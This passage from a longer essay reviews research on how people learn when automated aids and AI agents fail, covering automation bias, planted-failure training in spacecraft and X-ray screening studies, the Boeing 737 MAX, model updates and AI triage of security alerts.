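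Knowing what information a tool lacks gives a novice part of a failure model more quickly, because the novice can predict some of the tool's mistakes before seeing any. The clerk who knew that two volunteers had shared a taxi could have guessed that the agent would mistake their claims for duplicates.

But novices who come to resemble experienced workers don't necessarily make better decisions. Experienced workers can share a blind spot, and a novice who copies their pattern will copy that too. Without agreed right answers, no one can calculate a d′ for either group. Kawakami and colleagues argue that the better test in this kind of work is whether people weigh the prediction against information only they have.

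### Being told how often the tool is wrong

The simplest way to teach people where a tool fails is to tell them its error rate. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021) with 70 people from a Canadian university community who were new to finding naval mines. Participants searched for mines in sonar images, half of which contained a mine, while an automated aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine.

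The aid had two settings, both with an accuracy of 83% and a d′ of 2.00. In one, it raised false alarms on 12% of the images without mines and missed 22% of the mines. In the other, it raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Only half of the participants knew the false-alarm rate before each block of images.

With these rates, the chance of a mine where the aid drew a box was 87% in the first setting and 79% in the second. Where it drew no box, the chance was still 20% in the first and about 12% in the second. A supervisor who understood this would trust the absence of a box more in the second setting, where the aid raised more alarms, and would trust a box a little less.

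The uninformed group was more willing to report a mine when the aid raised more alarms, and their criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01. The informed group's criterion barely changed (1.12 and 1.09), and they trusted the aid more. But their sensitivity was no better than the uninformed group's, since knowing that the aid will flag 24% of empty images does not help anyone tell which ones.

Practice at the task itself seems to have helped far more. Participants got 70% of the images right in their first unaided block and 84% in their second, which was slightly better than they did with the aid. They were complete beginners, so this early gain was probably easier to make than later ones would be.

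### Debugging as a lesson

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a more active exercise. The study recruited 324 people online to judge whether hotel reviews came from real guests, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The analysis covered the 234 who passed every attention check. The AI highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer. Participants judged ten reviews, and most of them then "debugged" the AI on eight more by saying whether its advice was correct and fixing misleading highlights. They got feedback on each review. A control group judged the same eight without feedback. Then everyone judged another ten.

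The researchers hoped the exercise would teach people when to rely on the AI, but accuracy among those who did it fell from 67% to 63%. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. The AI was better at the task than they were, so relying on it less lowered their accuracy.

The design of the exercise may explain this. To encourage a critical attitude, it included four cases out of eight in which the AI was wrong, so anyone who took the cases as typical would have concluded that the AI was right only half the time. People already underestimated it, guessing that it had been right on about 5.8 of the first ten reviews when it had been right on eight. Those who saw the AI's mistakes first showed one of the clearest drops in reliance.

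However, the change in reliance did not differ significantly between the control group and the other groups, so the exercise may not have caused all of the decline. There is stronger evidence that eight cases with feedback did not teach people to recognise bad advice. Deliberately exposing trainees to failures can work only if they also learn how often the tool fails or what the failures have in common.

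### Pilots after years of practice

None of these experiments lasted longer than a few hours. Airline pilots show what much longer experience does. They already know how to fly, have had weeks of training on the aircraft type, and use its automation almost every working day.

In the 1980s, airlines introduced aircraft whose flight-management computers could follow a whole route, changing speed and altitude along the way. *Human Factors of Advanced Technology ("Glass Cockpit") Transport Aircraft* (Wiener, 1989), a study for NASA, surveyed pilots of one such aircraft, the Boeing 757. About 55% said the automation still surprised them after more than a year of flying the plane. *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation* (Sarter and Woods, 1992) found much the same among Boeing 737 pilots at another airline.

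A surprise reported in a questionnaire might be trivial, so Sarter and Woods followed up with a simulator experiment in 1994. Twenty airline pilots flew a scenario with events chosen to reveal gaps in their understanding of the flight-management system. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations. The gaps appeared mainly in unusual ones, and they mattered most when there was little time to think.

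That fits how rarely some situations come up. A pilot might use the same few modes on every flight and meet an unusual combination once in several years. The system can also change mode without a command from the pilot, and the only sign may be a small change of letters on a display. After thousands of hours, a pilot can understand the system's ordinary behaviour very well and still have large gaps in their knowledge of how it behaves in unusual situations. Aircraft and training have changed since the early 1990s, so the 55% is not a current figure.

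### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. In certain conditions, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

Pilots qualified on the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer-based course with no simulator session. The manuals most of them used did not explain MCAS. Boeing had commercial reasons to keep training short. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

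In October 2018 a sensor fault set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and landed safely, with the help of an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. Pilots elsewhere had flown the MAX for over a year without finding out that MCAS existed, because it rarely activated.

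Boeing and the US regulator then told pilots how to respond, but knowing this was not enough for the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to recover when the same kind of fault occurred in March 2019. The crew switched off the motor, but they could not move the stabiliser by hand at the speed they were flying. They turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

The main fault was a design that let one sensor put the Boeing 737 MAX into a dive, and better training would have been a poor substitute for fixing it. The regulator required both software changes and simulator training before the aircraft returned to service. But the case also shows that general experience gives little protection against a new kind of failure, because what these pilots understood, often well, was how the previous aircraft could fail.

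### When an update changes the errors

People who supervise software face a version of this problem whenever a developer replaces a tool's model. Bansal and colleagues tested this by updating the AI, Marvin, halfway through a game of 150 objects, which raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the updated Marvin made only some of its old errors, and might now fail only on small blue squares. For others, it made a new kind of error.

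Workers whose Marvin made no new kinds of error earned more after the update. Workers who faced new kinds of error earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, though their performance later stabilised as they learned the new error pattern.

In the game, a worker with an outdated model of Marvin's failures can earn less than one with no model at all. In the extreme case, all of Marvin's new errors fall outside the old pattern. A worker who still rejects advice on the blue squares accepts it on the other 80% of objects. Marvin is now wrong on 15 of every 100 objects, and the worker accepts the advice on all 15. The worker earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object, down from 3.2. Someone who knew nothing about Marvin and accepted everything would earn 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent.

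Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They trained simple models on 200 examples and then on 5,000. One that predicted deaths in hospital improved overall, but its score was only 0.40, so the new version got wrong 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Developers can reduce these new errors by penalizing them during training, which up to a point lowers accuracy only slightly.

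Large language models have the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared how well successive models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Newer versions got some items wrong that older ones had got right, known as regressions, even when their overall scores improved. With one prompting method, replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 produced a regression rate of 6.7%. With another, small updates were much more disruptive, so a supervisor could not have judged the risk from the version number.

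People seem to adapt when they know the tool is new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. They had settled into fixed ways of wording their requests, but with GPT-4 they began to vary their wording again, about as much as new users do. This is evidence that they were exploring, though not that they were learning where GPT-4 failed. They had chosen the new model themselves, whereas an office worker may not know that the model has changed.

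A drop in quality does not reliably alert people. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) calls the wider problem "update opacity", meaning that users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. He imagines a doctor who enters the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses, the newer of which is not necessarily better. He considers remedies such as explaining how the old and new versions differ on a case, or reporting changes in performance after each update, but argues that all of them have significant limitations or risks.

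Frequent updates also shorten the time available for learning. If the charity's agent changed every three months, a clerk handling 40 claims a day would process about 2,400 claims with each version. At one error in 200 claims, the agent would make about 12 errors in that time, and a clerk who noticed 28% of them would see only three or four before the next version arrived.

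## Practising on planted failures

A planted failure is a known error that someone inserts to train or test the person supervising a system. Airports, for example, add images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. A clerk who would notice only three or four of an agent's errors before the next update could see as many in an afternoon if they were planted. Between 2006 and 2012, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology published a series of experiments that measured what people learn from one or two planted failures.

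### The simulated spacecraft

The participants supervised a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and carbon dioxide within safe limits by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. A diagnostic aid called AFIRA then raised an alarm, named the cause and proposed a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to record a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so checking AFIRA competed with these tasks.

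AFIRA could fail to raise an alarm during a fault, and a participant who relied on it would then make an omission error. It could also raise the alarm but give the wrong cause, and ordering the repair it proposed would be a commission error.

The participants were engineering students who were new to the simulation. They spent at least four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand before they used AFIRA. When tested, they were still novices with AFIRA but had a working knowledge of the plant.

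### Practice with missed alarms

For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) recruited 24 students for two four-hour sessions and analysed results from 23. In the second session, the researchers introduced the diagnostic aid AFIRA, warned everyone that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. The students then practised with it for an hour and encountered ten faults. AFIRA detected all ten for half of the students and missed two for the others. The students recorded the faults they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback on their records every 20 minutes, so nobody could finish the practice unaware that AFIRA had missed something.

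The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Eight of the ten students who had only been warned failed to notice that fault before it became critical, compared with two of the eleven who had practised with missed alarms. The groups were tiny, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

AFIRA missed another fault three faults later. This time, 22% of the warned-only group and 18% of the practised group failed to notice. The warned-only students had just been through a missed alarm in the test, and most of them presumably realised it once the readings went far out of range. This gave them much the same experience that the practised group had in training.

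The practised students also checked more readings before anything went wrong. In the quiet minutes before each of the first nine faults, they looked up about 19 readings a minute, while the students who had only been warned looked up about 14.

For the last fault, AFIRA raised the alarm but gave a false diagnosis. Seventeen of the 23 students (74%) ordered the wrong repair, at almost the same rate in both groups. Both groups had been checking about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. Practice with missed alarms had taught students to look for problems that AFIRA had not reported, but not to question its diagnosis of the problems it did report.

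The Berlin group had found the reverse in 2006. According to Bahner and colleagues, students in that experiment who met false diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the plant any more closely when AFIRA was silent.

This makes sense because every diagnosis AFIRA gave in the 2008 training was correct, so the students had evidence against its alarms but not its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues regard such precise trust as desirable and conclude that training should include failures of every function people rely on.

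For the charity clerk, this would mean practising on errors in rows the agent had not flagged and on sound claims it had wrongly flagged as duplicates. The benefit might be even narrower, and a clerk who had practised on a planted currency error might be no better at spotting a wrong date. The Berlin experiments did not test this, because they compared only failures of the alarm with failures of the diagnosis.

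### Practice with one false diagnosis

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) studied a larger group of 88 students. Before using AFIRA, each student had to pass a 45-minute test of finding and fixing faults by hand. The students then had a short practice session in which AFIRA was always right, but were warned that it would not always be.

Half of the students saw a false diagnosis at the start of the main session. All the students then saw 5 or 20 correct diagnoses followed by a false one, and the simulation stopped as soon as they accepted or rejected it. The table shows how many accepted the final one.

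| Correct diagnoses just before the final false one | No earlier false diagnosis | One earlier false diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

A single false diagnosis was therefore associated with a much lower rate of commission errors later in the session (p < 0.03). But the difference would not have reached the usual threshold for statistical significance if one more student in the right-hand column had accepted the final diagnosis.

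The results show that experiencing a failure adds a great deal to a warning. They do not show that the warning was useless, because every student in both experiments heard one.

Students who had met the early false diagnosis checked 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify AFIRA's later diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the other students. The two groups did not differ significantly in the time they took. Neither paper reports how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so it is impossible to calculate d′ for either group.

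### How long the lesson lasts

Reichenbach and colleagues also asked students to rate their trust in AFIRA every half hour. Trust fell sharply after the early false diagnosis and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its starting level. The students' checking stayed close to complete for the whole two hours, even as they said they trusted AFIRA more. A manager who surveyed staff about their trust in a tool could therefore misjudge how carefully they were checking it.

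The error counts are less encouraging. The early failure made a clear difference after five correct diagnoses, when there were no errors with it and six without it. After 20 correct diagnoses, there were two errors with it and three without it. The benefit may have mostly worn off by then, or the numbers may be too small to show it.

All of this took place within one session. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the same experiment more fully, along with an earlier one. It notes that the effects of experience with a system develop over months and years in real work, while a laboratory study has to fit them into a few hours. The Berlin experiments did not test whether students still checked as carefully on a later day. There is reason to expect some of that care to fade in ordinary work, since a visible failure seems to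 make people check an AI agent's code more carefully only for a short time.

An organisation could get around this by planting failures repeatedly, but these experiments give little guidance on how often. Twenty correct diagnoses took the students two hours, while 20 correct claims would take the charity's clerk half a day.

### Looking without noticing

The obvious explanation for a commission error is that the person did not check, which the Berlin group could test because the simulation logged every click. In the first of the two experiments that Manzey and colleagues report, 42 students worked with one of three versions of AFIRA, which differed in how much of the repair they carried out. After 18 correct diagnoses, AFIRA gave a false one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Another 14 students had no aid, and 13 of them diagnosed the same fault correctly. Most of the students AFIRA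 misled could therefore probably have diagnosed the fault on their own.

Only seven of the 18 had skipped a reading they needed. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that AFIRA was wrong, but still ordered the wrong repair.

According to the logs, students who caught the false diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, as people do when they notice an inconsistency. Those who followed it went through the readings at their normal speed. They appeared to be carrying out the checking routine from their training without comparing the readings with what AFIRA had told them.

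Reichenbach and colleagues tested this idea more directly. As soon as students had accepted or rejected the final false diagnosis, the researchers asked them what AFIRA had diagnosed, which readings they had checked and how those readings related to one another. Of the 11 students who had followed the false diagnosis, six had not checked all the readings they needed. The other five had opened all of them, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Among the 77 students who had rejected the false diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling their readings.

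Three of the four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if AFIRA's diagnosis were right, but it had been much lower. They may never have taken in the real figure, or they may have taken it in and later misremembered it because they had accepted the diagnosis. A question asked after the decision can't separate these explanations, and either would rest on very few people.

The eleventh student is the odd one out. He remembered all the contradictory readings, followed AFIRA anyway and could not give a clear reason.

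In other work, people do look less. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes an eye-tracking study of mammogram reading that Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Readers' median cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also looked at fewer points in those images and for less time. An all-clear gives people a reason to stop searching, whereas AFIRA's diagnoses came with a short list of readings that the students had learned to check.

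The difference matters for training because a rule that the clerk must open the receipt for every claim would help someone who has stopped looking, but would do little for someone who opens the receipt for row 212, sees "84.00" and doesn't notice that the currency is francs. The software's log would show a complete check in both cases. A planted failure is more informative because it shows whether the clerk noticed the error.

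### Why the error rates differ so much

Students who had never seen AFIRA give a false diagnosis followed their first one far more often in some Berlin experiments than in others.

| Experiment | Test of fault-finding before the main session | Followed their first false diagnosis at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | None reported | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, earlier experiment | Written test, which everyone passed | 18 of 42 (43%) |
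| Reichenbach and colleagues | Practical test, which students had to pass to take part | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |

None of the papers explains the differences, so any explanation is an inference. The table suggests that skill at the task protects people. The 2010 experiment admitted only students who had shown that they could find faults by hand, and these students may have more easily noticed when readings did not fit AFIRA's diagnosis. They also had more training, spread over an extra day.

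The 2008 experiment also had no group that diagnosed the last fault without AFIRA. Some of the 17 students who followed the false diagnosis might have got the cause wrong by themselves, so the 74% may reflect lack of skill as well as automation bias. Those students had also just dealt with two missed alarms, which may have led them to focus on whether AFIRA would report the next fault instead of whether its diagnosis was right.

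Other differences between the experiments seem less important. AFIRA carried out the repairs itself in 2010 but not in 2008, but Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference in commission errors between versions that did and did not carry out repairs. There were about 20 correct diagnoses beforehand in 2008, 18 in the middle experiment, and either 5 or 20 in 2010, when the number made no significant difference.

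Manzey and colleagues mention another Berlin experiment that fits the skill explanation less well. Only 21% of students followed a false diagnosis, but some of those students had already met false diagnoses in training. Because the groups were so small and the faults differed, none of these percentages reliably estimates how often supervisors in general would be fooled. The comparisons between groups within each experiment are much more trustworthy.

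### Whether training can prevent automation bias

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey was also an author of all the Berlin studies, which found that a planted failure can sharply reduce this bias.

The experiments contradict the claim if "prevent" means "reduce", but not if it means "eliminate". Two of the 44 students who had already met a false diagnosis still followed the next one, and 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked a fault. The group with no errors had only 22 people, so its true error rate could have been as high as about 13%. Manzey and colleagues suggest using experience of failures in training, and cite the review in support.

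The review gives attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias, which it attributes to an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. This is a reason to expect some errors to persist after any course. A planted failure can change what a clerk expects from the agent, but the clerk will still have other work to do and will still see mostly correct claims.

Research on instructions alone is also more mixed than the review's conclusion suggests. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simple flight simulator, alone or in pairs. An automated aid told them when to press certain buttons, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the gauges and map on their screen were always right.

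Some students learned only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others learned that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group followed an average of 3.84, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Teaching students about the errors therefore reduced commission errors by about a third, while ordering them to check had no reliable effect. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction didn't help either, and neither did adding a second crew member.

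None of this reduced omission errors. In their journal article on the experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Students had room to improve, since they missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. In a separate experiment in the NASA report, students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of six such events, while those with an aid missed 2.44.

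Skitka does not report how often each group ignored correct instructions, so learning about the errors may partly have made students more suspicious of everything. Even so, explaining omission errors did not help these students notice events that the aid had failed to announce, whereas two missed alarms in practice apparently did help participants in Berlin. A warning that an aid may stay silent gives people nothing to react to when it does. People who have already missed something because of that silence may develop a habit of checking anyway. However, no single experiment here compared an explanation with a planted failure, and the flight simulator and the spacecraft were different tasks.

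Longer courses don't remove the problem either. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, describes a trial in which 44 doctors took 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors. They then diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. The newsletter concludes that formal training does not prevent automation bias. But every doctor in the trial took the course, so the trial cannot show how many more errors they would have made without it.

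### When planted failures are likely to help

In the exercise where people debugged an AI's judgments of hotel reviews, they also practised on planted failures but became less accurate. Two differences from the Berlin training may explain the contrast.

The first is the rate of failure, which the hotel exercise made look much higher than it was. In Berlin, AFIRA missed two of the ten faults in training and two of the 14 in the test, so students who took the practice as typical were roughly right. A trainer who fills a practice workbook with errors should at least tell the clerk how rare they are in ordinary use.

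The other difference is that the Berlin students could check whether AFIRA was right by comparing its diagnosis with the readings, which they had spent hours learning to do. Someone reading a hotel review has no way to check whether the guest was real. A planted failure probably works mainly by getting people to use checks they already know. It could remind the charity's clerk to read the currency on each receipt, but it would not teach someone who knew nothing about tax to recognise a wrong tax rule.

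## Spotting rare threats and sorting alerts in security work

Airport X-ray screeners and the analysts who guard company networks both work with automated detectors, and almost everything they examine is harmless. Researchers have measured how thousands of airport screeners learn the job and have tested them with threats planted in real luggage. Researchers know much less about how network analysts learn.

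### Learning to read an X-ray

Screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide which bags need a search. Merks and Schwaninger explain why this is hard in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre that also supplies training software. Many objects look very different under X-ray, a switchblade can resemble a pen, and even a gun is difficult to recognise from an unusual angle. Newer machines draw coloured frames around anything that might be explosive, but screeners tend to ignore many of these frames and sometimes can't tell bare explosives from harmless organic material.

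Initial training for airport screeners takes weeks. GardaWorld, which staffs checkpoints at 28 Canadian airports, says its recruits complete 120 hours of training before their first day. In Europe, rules require at least six hours of image training and testing every six months after initial training.

The first improvements come quickly. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had 16 young adults search X-ray images for knives in sessions of 300 images, with feedback after each image. Between the first session and the fourth, the share of knives they found rose from 71% to 80%, while false alarms stayed at 4–5%. Those averages correspond to a rise in sensitivity (d′) from about 2.2 to 2.6. Judging by response times, participants spent only about an hour looking at images across the four sessions.

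Eye tracking showed that participants looked at or near the knife about as often in the fourth session as in the first, in roughly two-thirds of the images that contained one. But once they had looked at it, they reported it 89% of the time in the fourth session, up from 77% in the first. Practice with feedback made them less likely to look at a knife and miss it, a problem similar to that of the Berlin students who opened the right readings without taking them in.

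In a fifth session with knives of different shapes, the share found fell to 76%, so only some of the skill had carried over.

### The curve after fifty hours

Halbherr and colleagues (2013) followed 5,717 screeners over four years. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019), detection improved with the logarithm of the hours spent on computer-based training, and the large gains came in roughly the first 50 hours. CASRA considers training beyond that point useful mainly for maintaining performance. In a separate pilot study, CASRA (2019) found a significant improvement after less than ten hours.

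A logarithmic curve has the form

P(t) = a + b ln t

where t is hours of training, and a and b are constants. Every doubling of the hours brings the same gain, so going from 5 hours to 50 helps as much as going from 50 to 500. At the European minimum of 12 hours a year, the first 50 hours would take a little over four years and the next 450 would take more than 37. The curve never quite levels off, but for someone with an ordinary career it might as well.

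The kind of training matters as well as the hours. In a comparison cited in CASRA's newsletter, an adaptive program with a large library of threats, shown from many angles, was very effective, while a non-adaptive program with a smaller library was not. CASRA has a commercial interest in this result, and its chairman, Schwaninger, is an author of both the comparison and the study of 5,717 screeners.

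### What an automated aid adds

Chavaillaz and colleagues tested whether an automated aid could make up for a lack of experience. They recruited 31 students who had never screened baggage and 30 certified screeners with up to three years' experience, and excluded one student who performed very poorly. That left four groups of 15. Everyone searched 265 greyscale images for guns and knives, which appeared in half of them.

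Two of the groups could use an aid that indicated whether it had detected a weapon and, on request, drew a frame around it. The aid never missed a weapon, but it sometimes raised a false alarm or framed the wrong object. The values in the last two columns of the table are approximate because they are calculated from each group's average d′ and c.

| Group | d′ | c | Weapons reported | Harmless bags stopped |
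|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no aid | 1.15 | 0.63 | 48% | 11% |
| Students with aid | 1.49 | 0.30 | 67% | 15% |
| Screeners, no aid | 2.29 | 0.43 | 76% | 6% |
| Screeners with aid | 2.33 | 0.17 | 84% | 9% |

The aid improved the students' sensitivity (p = 0.003) but closed only about 30% of the gap between them and the unaided screeners. The screeners' sensitivity barely changed (p = 0.676). Both groups' criterion fell with the aid, so the screeners probably caught more weapons and also stopped more harmless bags.

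A direct test of whether the aid helped students more than screeners gave p = 0.060, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than those two p-values suggest. The aid was also optional, and three of the 15 screeners left it switched off throughout. Professionals find guns and knives fairly easy to spot, and might have gained more from help with explosives.

The students did not trust the aid too much. They stopped about 12% of the bags it cleared, compared with 4% for the screeners who used it, even though it was always right when it reported no weapon. Nobody had told the students what kinds of mistake it made. Because the aid never missed a weapon, the experiment could not produce the omission errors that matter most at an airport. A student who learned to accept every all-clear would have done well here but might do badly with a less reliable aid.

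### Why people miss rare threats

Half of the bags in that experiment contained a weapon, but almost no bags at a real checkpoint do. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening experiment in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

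The effect is mostly a change in criterion, meaning how willing people are to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.80 standard deviations. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, hardly changed (0.13 standard deviations, p = 0.265). The smaller studies reported the largest shifts in criterion, so the true average may be lower. Professional searchers showed no reliable difference from novices, which suggests that experience alone doesn't protect people from the effect.

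Signal-detection theory shows why the shift is tempting. If p is the share of bags that contain a threat, the criterion with the lowest average cost is

c* = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

Suppose a screener has a d′ of 2.29, like the unaided professionals in the table, and treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If half the bags contain a threat, c* is 0 and the screener catches 87% of threats. If only 2% do, c* rises to 1.70 and the screener catches 29%. That criterion still gives the highest possible share of correct decisions, because nearly every bag is harmless. If missing a threat is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary search, c* returns to 0, still at 2%. Most people would consider a missed bomb far worse than that, so a screener who tries to be right as often as possible has the wrong goal.

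Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found a significantly larger shift in studies where people were told after every image whether they had been right (p = 0.034). When threats are rare, most of that feedback confirms that a harmless bag was harmless, which may teach people to expect no threats. The charity's clerk could learn the same lesson if a message after each approved claim confirmed that the approval was correct.

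Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including slowing them down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one worked, and it also increased false alarms. In that method, people searched for long stretches with few targets and no feedback, interrupted by short bursts with common targets and feedback.

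Bursts of frequent threats also seem to help professional screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained screeners checked five sets of bags. Threats were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The screeners found a larger share of the threats in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. If the burst mainly lowered their criterion for calling a bag dangerous, they would also have stopped more harmless bags.

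People may detect less during long watches as their attention fades, so screeners commonly change position after about 20 minutes. Sterchi (2023) reports in *Should Security Officers Be Limited to 20 Minutes of X-Ray Image Screening?* that screeners could maintain their performance for an hour in the laboratory. A checkpoint has more noise, queues and distractions, so this result alone is a weak reason to lengthen shifts at the screen.

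### Fictional threats in real luggage

Many airports continuously plant fictional threats with software called threat image projection. It adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to between 1% and 4% of the passenger bags on the screen. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the software immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the added image; otherwise, the bag goes for a further search. The software also records how many fictional threats each screener finds, and at many European airports, screeners who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they can screen again.

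These scores are useful only if they reflect how well people find real threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested this in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, using four years of data from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million fictional threats. They compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

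Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, and those with better scores on the fictional threats found it more often. A score one standard deviation higher corresponds to an increase in the success rate from 79% to roughly 85%. An earlier study, from 2017, found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

Screeners must see many threats before they can be scored fairly. After about 100, differences between screeners were consistent enough to give a first indication of who was doing well. Decisions with consequences for individuals, such as compulsory retraining, required about 214 on average. Chance explains much of this, because a screener who finds 80% of threats in the long run could easily score from 72% to 88% on a set of 100.

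The airport added fictional threats to 2.9% of bags. If the charity planted errors in its clerk's claims at the same rate, the clerk would need about 86 working days to see 100 of them.

The scores are also limited because they count only hits. The software cannot distinguish false alarms from bags stopped for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water, so no one can calculate d′ from its records.

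Some of the fictional threats are also easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 8% for threats projected onto bags and 65% for those on loose items in a tray. Anyone planting errors in an AI agent's work would have to avoid the same problem, or supervisors might learn to recognise the planted errors instead of real ones.

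It is less clear whether projection makes people better at the job. The average score at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but the screeners may have become familiar with the images, and there was no comparison group working without them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases in simulated breast screening did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Screeners who only ever see fictional threats may also assume a bag is safe once the software reports that it contains no fictional one. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly for this reason.

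### Sorting security alerts

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers for intrusions. Its software raises an alert whenever it detects something suspicious, such as a burst of failed logins. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes the first stage of the work, tier-1 triage, in which an analyst either closes each alert or escalates it for further investigation. A centre may receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and very few are real break-ins.

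Junior analysts usually start with triage, so they first have to learn what evidence to look for around an alert. For the failed logins, an analyst might search the centre's records to see whether a successful login followed, where it came from and what the account did next. One likely innocent explanation is that an employee had just changed their password. But a newcomer who doesn't know what is normal on that network will have trouble telling this from an attack, however well they know the software.

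X-ray screeners mostly have to find threats that no machine has flagged, while triage analysts have to keep taking alerts seriously when a machine raises too many. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from repeatedly dismissing harmless alerts. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of AI agents for triage, cites the data breach at the retailer Target as a case where people overlooked critical warnings. It also cites industry reports that 40–45% of alerts are false positives.

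### When AI does the sorting

AI agents can now do much of this triage. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent investigated 475 real threats and 319 false alarms. It missed 14 of the threats (2.9%) and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. According to the paper, more senior, tier-2 analysts working under time pressure typically detect 85–90% of threats and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms, which would give a d′ between about 1.6 and 2.1. However, the analysts' figures come from operational data, not from the same cases.

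*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports even better results for some models. On one set of alerts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified every real threat and 46 of the 50 false positives. Newer models have since surpassed Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A low miss rate makes the agent's misses harder for a supervisor to find. Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which ten are real threats, and its agent performs as it did in *SIR-Bench*. The agent would escalate nine or ten real threats and about 2,660 false alarms a day, and close the other 7,330 or so alerts. It would wrongly close a real threat about once every three and a half days, or once in roughly 25,000 closed alerts. A junior analyst who rechecked 200 closed alerts a day would come across one about every 125 working days, and would have to recognise it after seeing thousands of correct closures.

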